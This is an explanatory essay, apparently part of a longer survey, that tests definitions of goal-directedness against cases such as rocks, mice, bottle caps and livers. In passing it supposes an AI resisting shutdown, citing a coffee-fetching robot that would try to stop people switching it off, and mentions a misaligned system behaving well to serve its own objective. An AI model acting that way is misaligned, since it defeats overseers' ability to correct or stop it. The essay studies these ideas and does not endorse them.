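# Test cases and requirements for definitions of goal-directedness

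## What a definition of goal-directedness must decide

Goal-directedness is the property of behaving, or of being organised, so as to bring about some goal. A person driving to work is goal-directed, and so, on the usual view, is a mouse heading for a piece of cheese. For more than fifty years, psychologists have contrasted goal-directed behaviour, which is flexible but requires deliberation, with habit, which is quick and rigid. Philosophers use goals to explain what an action is. In artificial intelligence research, arguments about what advanced systems would do often assume that those systems will have goals.

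A definition of goal-directedness must give a rule for deciding which systems pursue goals, and people must be able to apply it to unfamiliar systems about which they have no ready opinion. A rock seems not to pursue a goal, while a chess program seems to, since it plays to win. A thermostat is harder to classify because it keeps a room near a set temperature and compensates for an open window, yet it is little more than a switch that responds to heat.

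A definition must also decide whether goal-directedness is a yes-or-no property or a graded one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) separates the question of which goal a system is optimising from the question of how far it can be seen as optimising any goal. It measures the second as a number, and contrasts this with an earlier definition by Kenton and colleagues that gives only a yes or a no. Most writers now treat the property as a matter of degree.

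### Why anyone wants a definition

The oldest use of goals is to predict behavior. Someone playing Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, cannot predict his next move but can predict with some confidence that Carlsen will win, because he is good at chess and wants to win. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, built on this kind of prediction in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the first of several posts he wrote on the subject in 2018 and 2019. In his account, saying that an agent pursues a goal means predicting what it will do in circumstances nobody has yet observed. For example, a robot cannot fetch coffee once it is off, so anyone who thinks fetching coffee is its goal should expect it to try to stop people from switching it off.

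A second use of a definition is to help say what agency is. MacDermott and colleagues summarise what philosophers call the standard theory, in which agency is the capacity for intentional action, meaning action explained by mental states such as goals. Attempts to classify AI agents also involve goal-directedness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, treats goal-directed behaviour as one dimension of an agent and divides it into intentionality, goal complexity, execution, resilience and adaptation. One of its scales, for purpose, starts at level zero with systems that have no representation of a goal and merely react. A definition should settle whether a thermostat's dial setting counts as a representation of a goal, and therefore whether the thermostat belongs at level zero.

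Arguments about the dangers of AI have driven most of the recent work on defining goal-directedness. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes one, the Misspecified Goal argument, in which very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals and, if those goals are even slightly wrong, will end up working against people. The argument applies only to systems that have goals. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, recalled that the first writing he read on AI risk assumed throughout that a superintelligent system would maximise something over the long-term future. This assumption was often unstated, which made it hard to question. He thought such systems would quite likely be goal-directed by default, for reasons of economic efficiency, but he denied that intelligence alone required it.

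Settling that dispute requires knowing which systems count as goal-directed. Shah acknowledged in his first post that there is no clear way to divide behaviour into goal-directed and not goal-directed, and the post's title describes its contents only as intuitions.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may still behave well when doing so serves that objective. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the system is aiming at as well as how well it performed.

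A definition that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. It might accurately describe how people explain one another and still be of little help in judging whether a machine is dangerous, a doubt Shah has raised about definitions built on explanation. Some purposes also don't require a formula. In *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, adamShimi (2020) asked for "deconfusion", a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for making a concept clear enough to discuss without talking nonsense. In his view, a mathematical definition would do, but so might a list of properties or a list of accepted examples with different levels of goal-directedness. He also gave a specific use for a good definition. Much of the writing on learned optimisers (trained systems that themselves run an optimisation process) assumes that the system has an explicit objective, and a good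 definition would show whether the same reasoning holds for systems without one.

### How a test case works

A test case is a system used to check whether a definition agrees with considered judgement. Classifying a rock as goal-directed is a false positive, and classifying a person planning a holiday as lacking goals is a false negative.

In his first post, Shah tested a natural first definition, that an agent is goal-directed if it searches over its possible actions and picks the one that scores best on some measure of goodness. An agent that searches for actions whose names begin with the letter A meets this definition, but Shah did not regard it as pursuing a goal, so it is a false positive. Many humans are false negatives, because they are goal-directed but, in his view, their brains contain no ready-made goal by which they choose actions. He concluded that this kind of search is neither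 sufficient nor necessary for goal-directedness.

Both verdicts can be disputed. One reader of the post replied that a patch is enough to handle the letter-A agent, since a definition could exclude any measure of goodness that depends on how the actions are labelled. Patching is a reasonable response to a single counterexample, but less so when each new case needs its own patch.

One reason to test a definition against such judgements is that intuitions may be to philosophy what experimental data are to science, as the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has suggested. Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reported her remark in their 2021 review of the literature, from which they also drew five requirements for a definition. They drew the moderate conclusion that a theory should agree with intuition in simple, obvious cases, and that anyone who rejects one basic intuition needs solid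 support from most of the others.

The comparison with data is weaker for the thermostat, because two thoughtful people can disagree about whether it has a goal without either making a mistake the other can point to. Two physicists who read the same dial will normally write down the same number. People are often more confident in comparisons than in verdicts about single cases. Someone unsure whether a thermostat has a goal may still be sure that a chess program is more goal-directed than a thermostat. Reversing that order would count against a measure, whatever it implied about either one alone.

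### Policies, utility functions and mechanisms

Most formal definitions borrow terms from decision theory. A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A *utility function* gives each outcome, or each history of outcomes, a number showing how much it is preferred. For a chess player, the numbers might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Adding a constant to every number, or multiplying them all by the same positive constant, doesn't change the preferences. When outcomes are uncertain, *expected utility* is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability.

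MacDermott and colleagues illustrate how the terms fit together with the example of a mouse at the centre of a grid. A block of cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right, and the mouse can observe which. The utility function gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. If the mouse's policy is to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, compared with 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 1 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese.

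This arithmetic doesn't show that the mouse wants cheese. The policy describes what the mouse does, and the utility function is an observer's chosen way of scoring the result. A definition of goal-directedness has to specify how the two are related.

A *behavioural* definition defines that link only by what the system does or would do. A *mechanistic* definition relies on how the system works inside. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* asks how the agent represents its goal and how it uses that representation. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe a mechanistic experiment in which Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on models' internal activations to tell whether the models had learned from sparse or dense loss functions. Xu and Rivera took sparsity as the mark of goal-directedness.

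The behavioural approach works on systems whose internals nobody can inspect, but it cannot distinguish two systems that would behave alike in every situation. Mechanistic work needs some way to recognise a goal among a system's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that researchers who train classifiers to do this do not first define a goal. They collect common examples of goal-directed systems and hope that the classifier generalises from them, so the choice of examples again depends on intuition.

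### Dennett's three stances

The best-known behavioural account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. Each can be applied, for example, to a chess program whose opponent has just left a queen undefended.

An engineer taking the *physical stance* would record the state of every circuit in the chess computer and use the laws of physics to calculate which move will appear on the screen. This would work in principle but take an absurd amount of work. Someone taking the *design stance* has read the code and ignores the circuits. She knows that the program looks a certain number of moves ahead and adds up the value of the pieces, so she works out which line of play will score highest, assuming the machine runs as designed. An onlooker taking the *intentional stance* knows nothing about the code. He ascribes to the program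 a belief that the queen is undefended and a desire to win, assumes that it acts rationally on them, and predicts that it will take the queen.

Each step saves work but adds an assumption that may be false. The design stance fails if a memory chip is faulty, and the intentional stance fails when the program plays irrationally, for instance in a position its designers didn't anticipate.

Dennett held that moving up a level is justified only if it makes prediction more accurate or easier. It does neither for a rock on a slope, because elementary physics already gives the answer. He applied the intentional stance to thermostats, although it helps only slightly there because their design is so easy to understand. He also held that any system the stance predicts well really does have beliefs and desires, whatever goes on inside it. Applied to goals, this means that a system is goal-directed if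 treating it as goal-directed helps predict its behavior. He left open how much better the prediction must be and whether accuracy should count for more than effort, and the formal versions of his idea differ mainly in how they answer these questions.

### The proposals

The definitions that the test cases will try are these:

- **Maximising some utility function.** A system is goal-directed if there is some utility function whose expected value its behaviour maximises, a formalisation that *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* mentions in order to reject it.
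- **Making an outcome likelier.** A system is goal-directed if it makes some outcome more likely than it would otherwise be; Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, comes close to this when she glosses the word as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".
- **Optimizing system.** In Alex Flint's term, an optimizing system tends from many starting states towards a smaller set of target states, and still does so when something disturbs it on the way.
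- **Intentional stance.** A system is goal-directed if ascribing beliefs, desires and rationality to it predicts its behaviour better than physics or knowledge of its design does.
- **Agents and devices.** Orseau and colleagues turn the intentional stance into a calculation of how probable it is, given some observed behaviour, that the system is an agent pursuing a goal and not a device following a mechanical rule.
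- **Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).** MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better than chance one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.
- **Kosoy's measure.** A policy scores highly if, for some goal, any program that does at least as well must be much longer than a description of the goal itself.
- **Internal search.** A system is goal-directed if it generates candidate actions or plans inside itself and selects among them by an explicitly represented objective.
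- **Adaptation.** A system is goal-directed if it would act differently were its actions to have different consequences.
- **Ngo's six traits.** Richard Ngo makes goal-directedness depend on self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (judging plans by their outcomes), scale (sensitivity to distant and long-term effects), coherence and flexibility, each of them a matter of degree.

### Optimisation and agency

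Two of these proposals, internal search and the optimizing system, are also the two common meanings of "optimisation", but optimisation and goal-directedness do not always coincide. A procedure that computes the square root of 2 by repeatedly correcting a guess is an optimizing system, because it reaches the same number from many starting points, but few people would say that it pursues a goal. A hopeless chess player has the goal of winning but seldom wins, so the player and the board may not form an optimizing system with victory as its target. This is a problem for Flint's classification, which places goal-directed agents inside the class of optimizing systems. If Dennett is right about the thermostat, internal search is not necessary for goal-directedness either. Shah had a further reason for keeping the terms separate: people who talk about optimisation usually presume that they know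 the agent's preference ordering, and he did not want to presume that the agent had one.

Agency is usually a broader notion than goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues call the ability to pursue goals a critical aspect of agency, and *Defining AI Agents* treats goal-directed behaviour as one of its several dimensions. Ngo uses the two words interchangeably, which helps explain why his list of traits includes self-awareness, which hardly any other definition of goal-directedness does. If a definition separates the two terms, a system such as a thermostat might count as pursuing a goal without being much of an agent.

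## Rocks: when anything can be said to have a goal

A rock lying in a field should be an easy case, because hardly anyone thinks it pursues a goal. But it counts as goal-directed under one of the definitions listed above, which requires only that a system's behaviour maximise the expected value of some utility function. Shah showed how to construct such a function for any system, by assigning a utility of 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to every other history. If the rock lies still all afternoon, that history scores 1 and a history in which it rolls into a ditch scores 0, so the rock could not have scored higher by behaving differently.

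### A utility function for every behaviour

Shah's original version scores each action separately, with U(h, a) = 1 if the system's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Because the score depends on the action and not its outcome, this also works when chance affects what happens next. If a history can end early, a system could collect more points by departing from its policy once and surviving longer. Giving no further points after the first departure solves this.

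His main example was a robot that just twitches, not one that wants to twitch for as long as possible and so might resist anyone who tried to switch it off. If the twitching robot breaks down tomorrow, the history that its utility function ranks highest includes that breakdown.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a system's reward from its behaviour, face a related difficulty, because a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. If every action earns nothing, no action earns less than another, so the rock and a chess grandmaster are both behaving optimally. A definition can exclude this case by requiring the system's behaviour to earn more than the alternatives. That requirement doesn't exclude Shah's function, which rewards only the rock's actual history.

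*Coherence arguments* hold that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can end up with a sure loss. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea. After three swaps she has the tea she started with and three pennies fewer. A very capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, and some readers concluded that it would therefore pursue goals. Shah wanted to block this inference. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from the research group AI Impacts, notes that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. Even a rock is coherent in this sense, and it can't lose money through a circle of trades because it doesn't trade.

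Shah's own reasons for expecting goal-directed systems are facts about how people build machines, so they have to enter the argument as separate premises.

One possible repair is to let the utility function depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on whole histories or on what the system does. This rules out some odd cases, such as a traveller who keeps paying to go round in a circle. She might be maximising a utility function over journeys, but it is hard to see how she could be maximising one over places. The repair doesn't rule out the rock, because "the rock is at this spot" describes a state of the world, and a utility function that gives 1 to that state and 0 to all others is about as simple as a utility function can be.

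In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett asked his audience to consider a similar object, the lectern in the lecture hall. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does, so the intentional stance predicts its behaviour correctly. If correct prediction were enough to make something an intentional system, everything would be one. Dennett answered that treating the lectern this way gives no new predictive power, because the audience already knew it would do nothing and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit.

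### Simple goals and cheap explanations

One way to turn Dennett's answer into a rule is to count only simple goals. This excludes behaviour that is complicated and aimless. If a robot twitches ten thousand times in no pattern, Shah's utility function for it has to spell out the whole sequence, and any reasonable limit on length will exclude it. But the rock still counts as having a goal, because "stay here" is very short. So the rule must also require that the goal explain the behaviour more briefly than a plain description of the mechanism does.

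A forum contributor writing as Ronny proposed this comparison in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah. Ronny agreed that every behaviour maximises some utility function, but argued that what matters is whether modelling the system that way is a good idea. Two computer programs could predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every movement the robot could make, and picks the movement with the highest utility. Both make the same predictions, but the second is much longer. The same is true for a rock, with "still" in place of "twitch".

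Ronny also compared Shah's utility function to blaming everything on a witch who lives down the street. Both theories fit whatever has happened but don't help predict what will happen next.

A moving rock makes a better test than a still one because there is motion to predict. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes the example of a falling stone from Dennett. Suppose someone throws a stone horizontally off a twenty-metre cliff at ten metres a second, and an onlooker says that it wants to reach the ground. That desire doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, since a stone that merely wanted to reach the ground could also drop straight down. Newton's laws imply that the stone keeps its horizontal speed while it falls faster and faster, so it lands about two seconds later and twenty metres out. The onlooker could add that the stone wants to reach the ground along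 that curve, but she would need Newton's laws to specify the curve.

Physics does have an optimising description of the fall. Of all the paths the stone could take from the clifftop to its landing point in the same time, it takes the one with the least *action*, a quantity calculated from its kinetic and potential energy along the way. This description is exact and about as short as Newton's laws, but using it requires knowing the landing point and time of arrival, and it predicts nothing that Newton's laws don't. The optimising description at best ties with Newton's laws, which is not enough to make the stone goal-directed under the comparative rule.

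Orseau and colleagues express the comparison as a probability. They describe a *device* by how its inputs lead to its outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. They start with even odds between the two kinds of description. They then calculate the probability of the observed behaviour under a weighted mixture of all the devices they consider, and under a similar mixture of agents. The probability that the system is an agent is the second probability divided by the sum of the two. If a stone's path were a hundred times more probable under the mixture of devices than under the mixture of agents, the stone would have about a 1 per cent chance of being an agent.

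In the most general version, the weight on each description halves with every extra bit of its length. Length depends on the programming language, but Ronny points out that the choice of language changes the result by at most an additive constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant matters less when the behaviour is long and complicated than it does for a rock, where both programs may be only a few dozen characters long and the constant could easily be larger than the difference in their lengths.

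Comparing lengths has a further problem, because a device can be any program, including one that contains a planner. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device therefore never adds more than the length of a general interpreter for agents. Even a chess grandmaster's behaviour can favour the agent description by only a fixed amount. Counting computation time as well as length greatly weakens this limit, but may cause the opposite error. Their framework counts every step a device computes but not the calculations an agent uses to plan, so if the penalty on devices is too heavy, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a steeper penalty on goals, with each extra bit cutting a goal's weight to a quarter instead of a half. The method can still reject rocks, but how firmly depends partly on settings that someone has to choose.

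Shah replied to Ronny that this explains what people mean by a goal but is no use as an argument about AI risk, because it proves too much. Many people without technical training, including many of his relatives, can best predict a laptop by supposing it is trying to do something, but they shouldn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. The objection works against one half of Ronny's proposal, in which a system *seems* goal-directed to you if modelling it as a maximiser is your best way of predicting it. In the other half, a system *is* goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it works by modelling it as a maximiser. The objection is weaker against this half, because the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on what Shah's relatives know about electronics.

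Another reader raised a practical doubt. To find out whether a maximiser is the most efficient model of a proposed AI system, a researcher would have to work out how the system behaves and compare that with how various maximisers would behave. By then she could probably say directly whether the system would deceive people, which was what she wanted to know.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

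MacDermott and colleagues also begin with Dennett, but they compare predictions based on a goal with chance rather than with a description of the mechanism. To calculate MEG, they first draw a causal model of the situation. For the mouse and the cheese, the model has three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves, and whether it gets the cheese. They then pick the variable that might be a decision, here the mouse's movement, and a utility function it might serve, here +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

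Next they need to know how a system with that goal would behave. They don't want to assume that it is competent, since a clumsy mouse may still be after cheese. So for every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it. They measure randomness by entropy, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it achieves it.

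For a single decision, each of these policies chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). The rationality parameter β measures how strongly the system favours better options. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that it chooses the best option approaches 1. If β is negative, it favours worse options.

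Finally, they find the value of β that best predicts what the system really does, and subtract the score for guessing at random. With n options to choose from:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log(probability the β-policy gives to the option chosen) − log(1/n)]

The logarithms are natural, and the average is over the choices the system actually makes. If there are several decisions, the terms for each are added.

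If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the policy that best predicts its behaviour also does so with probability 0.8. This policy has β = log 2, or about 0.69, because e^0.69 is 2, e^−0.69 is ½, and 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. Its average log-score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random between two directions scores log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always gets the cheese, the best prediction is certain and correct, which scores 0, so MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

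The same calculation gives a score to mice of every kind:

| Probability of going towards the cheese | Expected utility | Best-fitting β | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure has three properties. First, multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, does not change MEG. Earlier methods did not guarantee this. If a researcher put the utility function into the standard formula with β fixed at 1, a mouse that always gets the cheese would have a log-score of −0.13, and doubling all the utilities would improve this to −0.018. The mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the units had changed. With MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting β, so the prediction stays the same.

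Second, MEG can't be lower than zero or higher than the sum of log n over all the decisions. A system that acts completely at random scores zero, and a system that follows the only optimal policy reaches the maximum. One choice between two directions has a maximum of 0.69, while ten choices between four directions have a maximum of about 13.9. Larger problems allow higher scores because they give more chances to collect evidence that the behaviour isn't random, so raw scores from problems of different sizes are hard to compare.

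The third property is that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't affect. If nothing the system does changes the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that expected utility chooses completely at random, so the goal predicts the system's behavior no better than chance.

In the last row of the table, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high for wanting cheese as one that always gets it. This follows from the first property, which allows multiplying by a negative number. Multiplying by −1 turns a liking for cheese into an equally strong dislike. Decision theory normally allows only positive multiples. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the system's performance was an accident. For example, a student who gets all hundred answers wrong on a true-or-false test almost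 certainly knows the answers. For anyone who dislikes the result, they suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance, which they leave out only for simplicity.

MEG is also meant to deal with Shah's construction. Any measure of this kind must rule out utility functions that merely copy the behaviour they are supposed to explain. MacDermott and colleagues do this by letting the researcher define utility over variables that exclude the system's own actions. They admit that if the researcher includes the actions and allows enough utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score.

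### The cheese-craving stone

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG by replacing the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so behaving randomly and behaving optimally are the same for it, and it might seem to be pursuing the cheese as well as it could. They say this isn't itself a challenge to MEG, because the third property may already cover it.

The stone scores zero if, in the model, it has no influence on whether it gets the cheese. It also scores zero if it has only one option in the model, because by the second property the maximum score is then log 1, which is zero.

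Rajcic and Søgaard partly retract this in a footnote about the closely related case of a mouse with no cheese to find. They observe that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, and conclude that a zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal and that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The observation is correct, but it is a weak objection. A zero on this scale means that supposing the goal doesn't help prediction, whether or not a higher score was possible, so the behaviours are equal only in that none of them is goal-directed towards the cheese. The objection would matter if someone divided each score by the highest one available, because the result for the stone would be zero divided by zero.

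The stone can score as goal-directed if the modeller gives it options it never uses. A model could let the stone go left, go right or stay where it is, and record that it always stays. This isn't absurd, since the stone would move if somebody pushed it, and the push could bring it to the cheese. A utility function that gives 1 for the middle of the grid and 0 for anywhere else predicts the stone perfectly, while chance would predict it one time in three. The stone's goal-directedness with respect to its own final position is therefore log 3, or 1.10, which is the highest possible score. Like Dennett's lectern, the stone counts as having the goal of staying where it is.

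The stone also has a nonzero score for cheese. In this model the stone never gets the cheese, just like a mouse that avoids it. The best-fitting policy always avoids the cheese and is equally likely to stay still or move away, so it gives staying still a probability of ½. Choosing at random would give it ⅓. The score is log ½ − log ⅓ = 0.41, more than twice that of the mouse that gets the cheese four times out of five. The signed version of MEG would make it −0.41, so the stone would count as averse to cheese.

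Excluding the stone's actions from the utility function doesn't help here, because its position shows what it did. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the measure depends heavily on the choice of variables, and recommend reading it as the evidence a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. A modeller can get the right verdict by leaving "go left" off the stone's list of options, but she relies on what she already knows about stones to do so. Someone faced with an unfamiliar machine may not know which of its apparent options are real.

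The underlying difficulty is that MEG compares the goal only with chance. Few things in nature choose at random from the moves an observer can think of, so almost any regular behaviour will beat chance for some goal. Dennett rejected the lectern because the audience could already predict its behaviour without mentioning desires. Ronny's comparison with the shortest mechanical program also requires a goal to improve on an explanation without one, as does Kosoy's measure in a different way. MEG does not compare "it wants to stay" with "it just lies there".

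### The black hole collector

After the stone, Rajcic and Søgaard bring back the mouse but replace the cheese with a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, so its random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour, as with the stone. Unlike the stone, though, the mouse has a real choice of movements. They ask whether the third property still gives the right answer and reply "maybe", because that depends on what it means to affect a utility function. One could model the mouse's choices as leading to different states that happen to have the same utility.

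They are right about the wording of the property, which requires that the mouse's actions have no causal effect on the variables that determine utility. If one of those variables records which side the mouse fell in from, the mouse's movements affect that variable, and the property doesn't strictly apply. But the proof only requires every policy to have the same expected utility, which is still true if the utility function gives the same value to falling in from either side. The mouse therefore scores zero for collecting black holes however the modeller divides up the states, so the example is not a counterexample to MEG with a known utility function.

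The result can change if the modeller looks for the best-fitting utility function instead of fixing one in advance. Suppose the mouse always goes left. If the model records the side of entry, a utility function that favours the left predicts the mouse's behaviour perfectly, and the mouse scores 0.69. If the model records only that the mouse fell in, the score is zero. To that extent the verdict depends, as Rajcic and Søgaard say, on how the modeller describes the world. But the 0.69 is a score for entering from the left, and it doesn't show that the mouse wants to be in a black hole.

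A mouse that wanted to fall into the black hole would also score zero in this grid. That could be a false negative, but no measure based only on this behaviour could avoid it, because a mouse that dreaded the hole would fall in too. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. To learn more about the mouse, someone would have to put it in a grid where it could avoid the hole.

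The black hole is an extreme case of a goal that is easy to achieve, and MacDermott and colleagues tested milder ones in a simulation called CliffWorld. An agent has to cross a four-by-ten grid to reach a goal in the far corner without going over a cliff, while gusts of wind sometimes push it towards the edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and then four, and measured the optimal policy each time. The score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. More policies do well at a larger goal, so one policy's success is weaker evidence that it is directed at that goal. When they searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described that behaviour better.

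Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a 2025 method from Everitt and colleagues might handle both the stone and the black hole better. It first estimates what a system is capable of, then works out the best behaviour within those limits. This is meant to separate a system that can't reach a goal from one that isn't trying, which is useful for a language model that could do a task but doesn't. The stone is a harder case because lying still is the best it can do, and it always does it. If the method only compared performance with capability, the stone would get the highest possible score. If it first subtracted the score expected by chance from both, each would be zero, leaving no basis for judging the stone.

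## Bottle caps, livers and balls in valleys

Another way to tell goal-directed systems from the rest is to ask what would happen without them. On this approach, a system optimises whatever would be much lower, or much less likely, if the system were absent or its parts were scrambled at random. A chess player optimises her chance of winning, because an empty chair in her place would lose. A rock lying in a field makes little difference to anything. Grace similarly describes goal-directedness as doing whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely.

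### Measuring the difference in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on the difference in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). An observer needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and some way of measuring how much of the whole space a group of outcomes takes up. She finds the share of the space that ranks at least as high as what really happened:

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as preferred as the actual one)

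The score is in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. The second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20.

Suppose a ball could come to rest anywhere along a valley 20 metres long, and places nearer the lowest point rank better. The ball stops 0.1 metres from that point. The places that rank at least as well as this one form a stretch of 0.2 metres, which is 1/100 of the valley, so the ball scores −log₂(1/100), or about 6.6 bits.

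That figure assumes that all the resting places were equally likely. An early critic asked in *How to measure optimisation power* what counts as a random try. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, replaces the even count with a default probability distribution, which describes what the observer expects if nobody acts. The score then depends heavily on what she knows. If she understands gravity and already gives the ball a 90 per cent chance of stopping within that stretch, its score is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) illustrates this with space probes landing on a planet covered in cloud. The probes keep rolling towards the same few spots, which surprises only observers who can't see the craters under the cloud.

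A reader of the review raised a different problem. If one button brings about the best possible world and the button next to it delivers a taco, pressing the first scores far more bits, although it takes no more skill. The formula depends only on how good and how improbable the result is, not on what the system had to do to get it.

Yudkowsky did not want to credit every improbable result to an optimiser, so he added the condition that no better description is available that does without optimisation. A coin that lands heads thirty times in a row scores 30 bits for the goal of landing heads, but "the coin always comes up heads" describes the results without supposing that the coin wants anything. In his view, describing a system as an optimiser is useful when an observer who disturbs it can't predict its next steps in detail but can still predict where it will end up. A ball in a smooth valley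 satisfies the formula but fails this condition, since anyone who knows a little mechanics can predict the whole roll.

### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Daniel Filan argued that definitions based on the difference a system makes give wrong results for bottle caps and livers. He was concerned that a company might train a controller to earn high reward without realising that the controller itself searches for actions that score well on some other measure that happened to match the reward during training. He wanted a definition that would let someone tell whether a program optimises by reading it, before running it.

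Filan's first example, which he credited to Abram Demski, was the cap on a bottle of water. The cap keeps the water in, and if it were missing or had a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill. The cap makes a large difference, so by this kind of definition it optimises for the water staying in the bottle. Filan thought this was plainly wrong, because the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

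Filan didn't find the cap a very compelling case, though, because Yudkowsky's extra condition already excludes it. It is simpler to describe the cap as a rigid thing of a certain shape than as something trying to keep water in. But Filan was uneasy about relying on that condition, because a program may fall short of its objective in ways that are complicated but easy to predict from its source code, and he thought such a program should still count as an optimiser. If a mechanical description is always simpler, the condition could exclude the programs he most wanted to detect.

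The liver is a harder case because it has no short mechanical description. Filan pointed out that without a liver he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower. He also could not easily imagine his liver doing anything else that would make the balance much higher, given how the rest of his body works. Judged by the difference it makes, the liver is therefore close to a perfect optimiser of his bank balance. But it seems much more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals needed for digestion.

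Filan later explained that he did not object to calling the liver an optimiser of something, since it does several jobs reliably and helps keep the body's chemistry steady. He denied only that it optimises income. The liver therefore tests whether a definition identifies the right goal, and a definition could fail this test while correctly implying that the liver has a goal.

Readers suggested several repairs. One was to look at the steps by which an object causes an effect. The liver affects its owner's bank balance only through the owner's health, so health is a better candidate for the liver's goal. But the liver affects health only through the blood, and the blood only through particular molecules, so this rule alone would give every object the goal of producing exactly its own immediate physical effects. The reader who proposed the rule saw this and added a penalty for complicated goals,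 which favours "health" over a long list of molecules.

Another reader proposed requiring that a system sense the thing it affects, have at least two ways of acting on it, and connect its sensing to its actions so as to increase some measure. The bottle cap fails because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver responds to the state of the blood but not to its owner's bank balance, so it might optimise the first but can't optimise the second. This seems to get both cases right. It is less clear whether a bubble rising through water towards lower pressure qualifies, since it responds to pressure in some sense but has no obvious alternative to rising. The proposer accepted the bubble as a borderline case.

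### When removing the player helps

The cap and the liver are false positives. Filan later described a false negative for the same kind of definition in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The title refers to a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility. In one example, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot him had she decided not to. She could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible.

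In Filan's version, he is playing the board game Go fairly well. He imagines what would follow from various moves and chooses the ones that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he starts playing badly, dies or vanishes. If Filan would win 60 per cent of such games and Shin 95 per cent, removing Filan raises his side's chance of winning by 35 percentage points. A definition based on the difference Filan makes would not count him as optimising for a win, and might even count him as trying to lose.

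One reader doubted that the example succeeds. The reader argued that if Filan's goal were for his side to win, failing to hand over to Shin would be a shortcoming in his pursuit of it, so perhaps his goal is to win by himself or to have fun. This reply would be reasonable if Filan knew that Shin was there. Since he doesn't, he hasn't considered and rejected handing over, and his moves are the ones anybody who wanted to win would make. The same reader admitted that mistaken beliefs are hard to accommodate in this approach.

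A defender could also ask what would happen if Filan and Shin both disappeared. That gives the right answer here, but it needs a rule about which backups to remove. Removing everything that might make up for losing Filan's liver, such as a transplant surgeon, would only make the liver seem more directed at increasing his income.

### Flint's optimizing systems

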